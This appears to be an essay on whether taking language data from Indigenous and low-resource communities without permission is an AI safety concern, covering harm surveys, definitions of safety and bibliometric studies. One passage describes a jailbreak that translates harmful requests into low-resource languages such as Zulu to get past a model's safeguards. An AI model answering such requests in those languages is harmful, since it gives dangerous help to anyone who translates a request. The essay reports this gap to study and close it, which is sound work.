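Most surveys start with an existing model and look for ways it might harm the people who use it or encounter its outputs. In its first version, *The AI risk repository* classified about 65% of risks as occurring after deployment and only about 10% as occurring before it. These figures reflect what researchers have written about and can't show when most harm happens. But they suggest that anyone who builds a new survey from old ones will find little about harms from producing models.

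Surveys also tend to count harm to individuals. Research ethics has a similar focus, for good reasons. As Mohamed and colleagues explain, scientists and officials wrote the modern codes after abuses such as the American syphilis study at Tuskegee, and the main principles include respect for each person's autonomy. That principle protects a patient from a researcher who claims that an experiment serves the greater good. It doesn't help a community whose archive holds the stories of people who have died, or one in which a single member sells recordings that belong to several families.

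Another reason is that researchers prefer harms they can observe and measure. Weidinger and colleagues label each risk "observed" or "anticipated", according to whether there is evidence of it in practice. That is sensible, but evidence is much easier to get for some harms than for others. A tester can count the insults in a model's responses to a thousand prompts, but can't reliably learn from those responses whether the owners of an archive agreed to its use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found that 94% of the AI safety papers examined from ten leading conferences relied on automated metrics.

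The choice of literature also affects which harms a survey includes. Shelby and colleagues searched a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm", then followed citations and added reports from a few organisations. They acknowledge that the literature they found mostly reflects Eurocentric views and that they did not cover campaigns by communities. A letter like the one the Mapuche authorities sent to Bill Gates in 2005 would be very hard to find this way, although it describes the harm more clearly than most academic papers do.

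### The case for a narrower list

There are good reasons to leave extraction out. A survey has to be short enough to use, and Shelby and colleagues limited the number of categories because they expected their main reader to be a practitioner who knew little about harms. Few engineers would finish reading a list of language model harms that also covered every injustice in the supply chain, from mining metals to shipping old servers. Copyright, labour conditions and Indigenous rights already have specialists who know far more about them than most people who test models.

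Testers also need to focus on harms they can test for. A government institute that receives a model a few weeks before release can check whether the model helps someone make a weapon, but probably won't see the contracts behind the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that careful analysis is especially valuable for emerging risks because so much about them is uncertain. An expert panel with a deadline will also do better work on eight subjects than on thirty.

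This defence is convincing for the *International AI Safety Report*, which states its limits openly, but less so for surveys addressed to developers. Weidinger and colleagues wanted to support responsible decisions at the organisations that build language models, and those organisations are best placed to find out where their data came from. They can also act most cheaply, since asking an archive for permission costs much less than retraining a model after a complaint.

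Weidinger and colleagues recommend looking for where a harm originates, because that may be the best place to prevent it. Their example is a model that leaks private data from its training set, which a developer can prevent by choosing the training data more carefully. By the same reasoning, a developer would check for permission before copying an archive. A survey can include one line telling developers to make that check and leave the details of Indigenous law to specialists.

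### Writing an entry for extraction

The colonial critique is a reason for surveys to cover who made the decisions that led to a harm. Mohamed and colleagues discuss an American health care algorithm that used past spending to choose patients for extra care. Less tended to be spent on Black patients, so the algorithm passed over many who needed help. Researchers found the problem by measuring it, which made it possible to correct. Under the colonial critique, it also matters that health systems had chosen these tools to help cut costs, and that the patients had no part in setting that goal. Similarly, a test may show that a speech recogniser makes too many mistakes in Cree, but finding out who decided that Cree speakers needed one takes a different kind of inquiry.

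History also helps developers understand that people whose schools punished them for speaking their language may not see a recording project as a favour. The critique adds the community as a party with rights of its own, besides those of each speaker.

A precise survey entry on extraction would also help the critics, because they would have to say what happened, to whom, and on what evidence. Critics have used the word for everything from scraping news sites to paying labellers badly, and a developer can't act on a term that broad. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that decolonial theory can reduce the world to the powerful and the oppressed, and can tempt writers to speak on behalf of other people.

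Extraction could be defined as using a community's recordings or archives to build a system without the agreement of the people entitled to give it. The evidence would be a list of the sources used in training, their licences, and a record of what the developer asked and the community answered. By Marie-Odile Junker's account, the team that copied the Algonquian dictionary's sentences did this in 2023, so a survey could mark the harm as observed. The definition doesn't mention colonialism, so a developer who rejects the historical argument could still use it.

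The entry would also need a way to judge severity. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights use three factors: how grave the effect is, how many people it reaches, and how fully it can be put right. The panel recommends applying human rights assessments throughout the development and use of AI, so these factors would suit its next report. For the community with the school website, the effect would be graver if the stories included sacred material. The effect would also be nearly impossible to reverse once people had downloaded the model. An unpaid fee would rank lower, since the company could still pay it.

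The number of people affected is harder to use fairly, because ranking harms by it alone would put almost any small language at the bottom. Three thousand speakers are few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, but they may be all the speakers a language has. A survey should therefore report the share of the community affected as well as the number of people, much as biologists treat the loss of fifty animals differently when it comes from a population of sixty.

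Surveys should list scraping public web pages separately from taking data from archives, because the case for requiring permission is weaker for public pages. If a survey combined the two, companies could use the dispute over public pages as a reason to do nothing about archives.

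## Is data extraction a safety concern?

Whether people who work on AI safety should deal with data extraction depends on what they mean by "safety", which has at least three senses in this debate. A university ethics committee uses it to mean protecting the people whom research affects. Broad safety covers any serious harm from AI systems, and narrow safety covers severe misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Copying a community's archive without permission is plainly a safety problem in the ethics committee's sense. It is also one under some versions of broad safety. Under narrow safety it isn't one in itself, though it might make other failures more likely.

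### Protecting the people whom research affects

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. The donors believed the samples were for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers also used them to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and some of the results contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Nobody was physically injured, but in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

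If safety means protecting people from what researchers do to them, extracting language data is a safety concern whenever it involves people's voices, stories or labour. One example is an elder who records stories for a school and whose recordings are later used to train a speech model.

United States federal rules for research on people offer limited protection against harm from the use of language data. They define a research subject as a living individual, so recordings of people who have died generally fall outside them. They also exempt much research on publicly available information, which would include a lot of scraping. Under these rules, ethics committees should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research, so a committee could approve a speech recogniser without asking how the police might use it. Companies that take no federal money usually don't have to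 follow the rules. Canada's policy for publicly funded research goes further and requires researchers to engage with an Indigenous community if their work is likely to affect its welfare.

### How far broad safety reaches

Some definitions of AI safety exclude data extraction, even though they are broad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. This excludes a company's copying of an archive, because the company's staff do the harm and the AI system doesn't exist yet. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines a safe AI system as one that avoids unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. This also excludes the copying, because the company intended it.

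One could reply that collecting data is part of making an AI system, so the harms of collecting it count among the dangers of AI, just as the dangers of coal include those to miners. Raji and Dobbe (2024) take this view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Their paper revises *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper is how to avoid negative side effects. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.

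Raji and Dobbe object that building an AI system has side effects too. They cite the treatment of annotators and the widespread privacy violations through which face recognition developers get the millions of faces they need. They call these "harms of production" and want safety researchers to consider them.

The vase is an imperfect comparison, because the robot breaks it by accident while a company copies an archive on purpose. Raji and Dobbe also compare side effects to externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on outsiders. This fits better, because a factory's owners know where its waste goes even if they don't want to poison anyone downstream.

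Their other cases support looking beyond the model. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Investigators also blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could check what test drivers were doing but rarely did. A company that keeps no record of who agreed to the use of its data has a comparable weakness, however well its model performs. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, continues the argument by drawing on system safety, an engineering tradition that studies organisations and technology together.

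Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend a broad view of AI safety with a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar engineering problem. Existential risk, the threat of human extinction or something comparably bad, came up mainly in the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of such a catastrophe resist safety measures in general. They still regard existential risk as an important subject.

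Their review supports the critics of extraction less than its title suggests. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which was bound to return many papers on ordinary engineering. None of their eight types of risk covers taking data without agreement. The closest is privacy violations from poor data management, which they classify as a way of misspecifying a system. They therefore show that safety research covers a broad range of engineering, but not that it addresses a community's right to refuse.

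Supporters of a broad view of AI safety also disagree about what kind of field AI safety is. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want it to grow out of established fields such as aviation safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it is a mistake to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and would judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits. Data extraction would more easily count as a safety concern under their approach, if they accept that harm done in building a system counts.

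### The African safety agenda

African researchers take the broad position closest to the colonial critique. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) define AI safety to include ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. They list "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's risks, along with faked election material, scarce computing power, job losses and the effects of climate change. They found that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed in a global index showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

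The five proposals are a human rights approach to policy, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. It could pick up incendiary stories in languages that platforms monitor poorly, such as Oromo.

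The plan responds well to the neglect of African languages but does less about extraction. Segun and colleagues use "dependency" mostly to mean that African governments rely on American and Chinese companies for cloud services, data centres and models. They also worry that companies will create new hierarchies among African languages by favouring the commercially useful ones. But their five proposals set no terms for collecting language data, and the early warning system would produce open datasets. Companies have already trained commercial models on earlier open datasets in African languages.

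The African Union's strategy, adopted in 2024, is more definite about culture. According to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, it has a separate category for risks to African values, including the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity. (This is Mubarak Raji, not Dobbe's co-author.) The strategy is not binding, but it shows that a body of 55 member states can treat cultural loss as a risk from AI without first deciding whether it belongs to "safety" or "ethics".

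### The case for keeping safety narrow

Someone who prefers narrow safety can agree that extraction is wrong and still want other people to deal with it. The main argument is about scale. If advanced AI had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be over eight million of the more than eight billion people now alive, even without counting future generations. Nobody could undo the damage, and few people know how to test for the risk. On this view, those people's time is too valuable to spend on data contracts.

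Silva and Serena Oduro, who oppose this position, quote two well-known versions of it from 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues will no longer matter once we are all extinct. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that machines much smarter than people threatened humanity more seriously than bias and discrimination did. Both men were answering interviewers, so these are not full arguments for the position.

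Tegmark is right about what would matter after extinction, but extinction isn't certain, and people have to treat each other decently in the meantime. The argument from scale is also about how to divide scarce effort. It gives an expert on biological weapons a good reason not to spend a month auditing speech data, but it doesn't excuse a company's data team from asking before it copies an archive, just as a busy intensive care unit doesn't excuse a hospital from getting patients' consent for minor operations.

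Data extraction would fit badly into the main tool of narrow safety, the frameworks that AI companies publish for handling dangerous capabilities. Under these frameworks, a capability such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon triggers extra safeguards or a halt. But how a company obtained its Māori recordings does not determine how capable its model is. A rule about permission would have to apply before training, and to weak models as well as strong ones.

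Silva and Oduro point out that most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination either. But Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes, and NVIDIA's requires a review by an independent ethics committee in cases of unlawful discrimination at scale. A company could send disputes about language data to a similar committee without treating them as dangerous capabilities.

### Distrust of the safety frame

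Silva and Oduro distrust how the safety field frames harm, so widening its scope would not satisfy them. They argue that whoever defines safety decides whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They draw on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that AI safety has intellectual roots in eugenics.

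The argument about roots is a weak reason to doubt the risks. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, and researchers are right to keep using correlation. The argument about who writes the definitions doesn't depend on that history, and Silva and Oduro have data relevant to it.

One study used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) and overtook ethics papers. Over the whole period, about 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers used data from human participants. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

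The contrast between 11% and 78% comes partly from how the labels were defined. Each paper got one main label. Safety meant work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, while ethics meant work on harm to people and groups, so ethics papers were likely to mention such harm more often. The coding rules also didn't count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic could be among the 89% of safety papers counted as not mentioning such harm.

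Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because companies act on it. They also used some measures that don't depend on the label. For example, they looked at the vocabulary in all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

The study was about race, so its figures can't show how safety researchers treat language communities. Its categories place consent, data work and decolonial perspectives under ethics, which suggests that research on extraction would usually be classed there too. But only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, about 1%, were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Extraction is probably a marginal subject in ethics research as well, so treating it as an ethics concern instead of a safety concern would not by itself get it much attention.

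One of their results is also awkward for defenders of a narrow definition of safety, because it shows that the definition has not made catastrophe the direct subject of most published safety research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI control, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Much of that work may help to prevent catastrophe, however, and the study left out companies' own reports, where they often publish their tests of dangerous capabilities.

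### Two research communities

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences and linked researchers who had written papers together. About 83% of these links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Among pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were connected by a chain of at most five links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

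Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two camps, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. This is weaker evidence of a divide than it sounds, because the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels. It mostly reflects a few researchers having very many co-authors. The camps are real, but plenty of people have worked on the subjects of both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields.

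The divide matters for extraction because studying it takes skills from both camps. Ethics researchers are more likely to know how to interview speakers and study consent, while safety researchers are more likely to know how to test a model's response to attacks in Hausa. Few language projects would have both kinds of expertise unless they sought it out.

### Four routes from extraction to a safety failure

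Data extraction could concern even researchers who define safety most narrowly if it makes dangerous failures more likely. It would have to create a condition, such as a lack of people who can test a model, that leads to such failures. There are four plausible routes, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of these routes than for others.

| Route | Does extraction bring it about? | Does it lead to safety failures? |
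|---|---|---|
| Languages without proper safety tests | Sometimes, if scraping makes a model fluent before anyone tests it | Yes, with good evidence of weaker safeguards |
| Too few evaluators who speak the language | Plausible but not shown | Some evidence, mostly of unreliable scoring |
| Lost trust and withheld data | Yes, in documented cases | Unknown |
| Collected data reused for surveillance | Possible but not traced | Yes, since abusive surveillance is itself a harm |

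The strongest evidence concerns untested languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, repeatedly finds that safeguards are weaker in languages with less data. In a 2023 experiment it covers, attackers who translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. GPT-4 is old, and government testers found a much smaller gap in 2025, but the gap is hard to measure well. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims to cover many languages often did not hold up for individual languages.

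Recent research also suggests why the gap persists. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to what the models had learned about safety in English. This correlation doesn't prove that the weak connection causes failures. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) warns that corrections made in English may not carry over to languages such as Tamil and Kannada. It also describes a promising fix, in which adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters improved its safety in all ten languages tested.

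This is a problem for narrow safety because the attacker doesn't have to speak the language. Someone in London could translate a request for help with a weapon into Zulu, send it to a chatbot, and translate the answer back. Weak safeguards in Zulu can therefore endanger people outside Zulu-speaking communities.

The weakness usually comes from having too little data, not from extraction, so more scraping might even reduce it. But scraping can be dangerous when it gives a model a new ability and nobody tests it. A model that barely knows Hausa can't give anyone useful instructions in it, but a company could scrape enough Hausa to make its model fluent without ever dealing with Hausa speakers who could test it. Asking speakers for permission wouldn't guarantee a test, but it would put the company in contact with people it could hire to do one.

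The shortage of evaluators is partly due to limited access to models, rather than a lack of speakers. Adan and colleagues report that automated scoring in the 2025 joint test of AI agents was unreliable in Telugu and Hindi as well as Kiswahili. Hindi alone has hundreds of millions of speakers, but India had no member institute in the network that ran the tests. In an earlier exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Some of those answers gave partial instructions for harmful acts beneath a disclaimer, which a poorly designed automated scorer could easily misclassify as a refusal.

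This is decent evidence that speakers notice things that matter, but it doesn't show that Kenya's limited role caused the scoring problems. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that Canada ran no models in any of the exercises, so low income can't be the whole explanation. The records also don't show that extraction caused the shortage of evaluators. Unpaid or badly paid language work could well discourage people from becoming evaluators, but testing this would require following the careers of people who do that work.

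Timing is a separate weakness. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents access to unreleased versions of proprietary models, so their results arrive after a company has decided to release the product. Independent work doesn't have to take much computing power, though. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the most independent projects in the sample, used only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for its study of speech data.

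The clearest proof that extraction leads people to withhold data is that the Algonquian dictionaries' Indigenous partners turned away careful linguists because another team had copied their sentences. The Havasupai banned Arizona State University's researchers from their land. It is unclear whether withheld language data has ever made a deployed AI system more dangerous. The effect would be hard to see because it would come from tests that nobody ran. Researchers could look for it by asking communities which requests they had refused and why, then checking whether the people who asked later released a product without testing it.

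Keeping data private can also improve safety tests. If test questions are on the open web, a crawler may add them to a model's training data, and the model can then pass because it has seen the answers. A community that keeps its test sentences to itself, as Te Hiku Media does with its recordings, could offer an evaluation that developers can't train for. A safety tester needs such a community's cooperation, but may never need a copy of its archive.

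Surveillance is the most disturbing way that extracting language data could lead to harm, but the evidence for it has a large gap. Intelligence agencies have paid for speech technology in small languages, and police in Xinjiang have collected voices, but none of these cases involves a recording known to have passed from a community archive to a police system. Segun and colleagues worry about surveillance in Africa, where Ugandan police said that face recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but their examples involve cameras and social media, not language data. If a government used a speech system to find and detain a minority's activists, many people would call that severe misuse, but most company frameworks would not cover it because they concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

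Safety projects could create the same danger. If an early warning system reads messages in Oromo, a government could use it to find its Oromo critics. Segun and colleagues ask for strong legal safeguards in general, but a system like this needs specific ones, including limits on who may search it and how long it keeps messages.

### What the label would gain and cost

Calling extraction a safety concern could win its critics more attention. Governments have set up safety institutes, companies have safety teams, and safety research has grown much faster than ethics research. An official who would ignore a complaint about colonialism might read one about a weakness in a model's safeguards. Language communities could also gain practical benefits, such as a budget for evaluators or access to models before release.

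The growth of safety research doesn't guarantee funding for work on extraction. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people stayed at about 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Work on race did not spread into the safety literature either, and it stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics papers. Even if researchers on extraction adopt the safety label, the money might still go to research on jailbreaks.

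A bigger problem with the safety label is that it can lead people to treat a right as a risk. A company can estimate a risk, reduce it and decide that the rest is acceptable. Suppose Māori speakers object that OpenAI used their recordings without asking, and the company replies that it has tested its model in Māori and found no dangerous behaviour. That is a reasonable answer to a safety complaint, but it doesn't address the objection that the decision was theirs to make. And if the case for permission depended on the four routes, weak evidence for them would also weaken that case.

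Treating extraction as a risk could encourage more of it. The natural remedy for weak safeguards in Hausa is more Hausa data, including examples of threats, abuse and dangerous requests. A safety team in a hurry could easily decide that protecting the public justifies scraping those examples. Safety work can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers framed the harm as an ethical problem, although safety measures caused it.

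Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint, the "scoping argument", that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. They contrast it with the "distraction argument", that speculative disasters draw money and talent away from existing harms. Both arguments are partly right. "Decolonise the dataset" gives an engineer very little to act on, but "do not train on this archive without the council's written agreement" is as clear as most security rules. Following that rule would also take almost nothing away from research on catastrophe, because a company's lawyers and data staff would do the work.

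Silva and Oduro warn that their findings should not be read as a case for absorbing research on race into the safety field on that field's existing terms. The same warning applies to language. Problems with language data should be called safety problems where that describes them accurately. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Zulu has a safety defect, and safety institutes should pay Zulu speakers to look for it, let them run the tests, and let them keep the test data. Whether a company may copy a Zulu archive is a question of permission, and the answer should not depend on whether the resulting model is safe.
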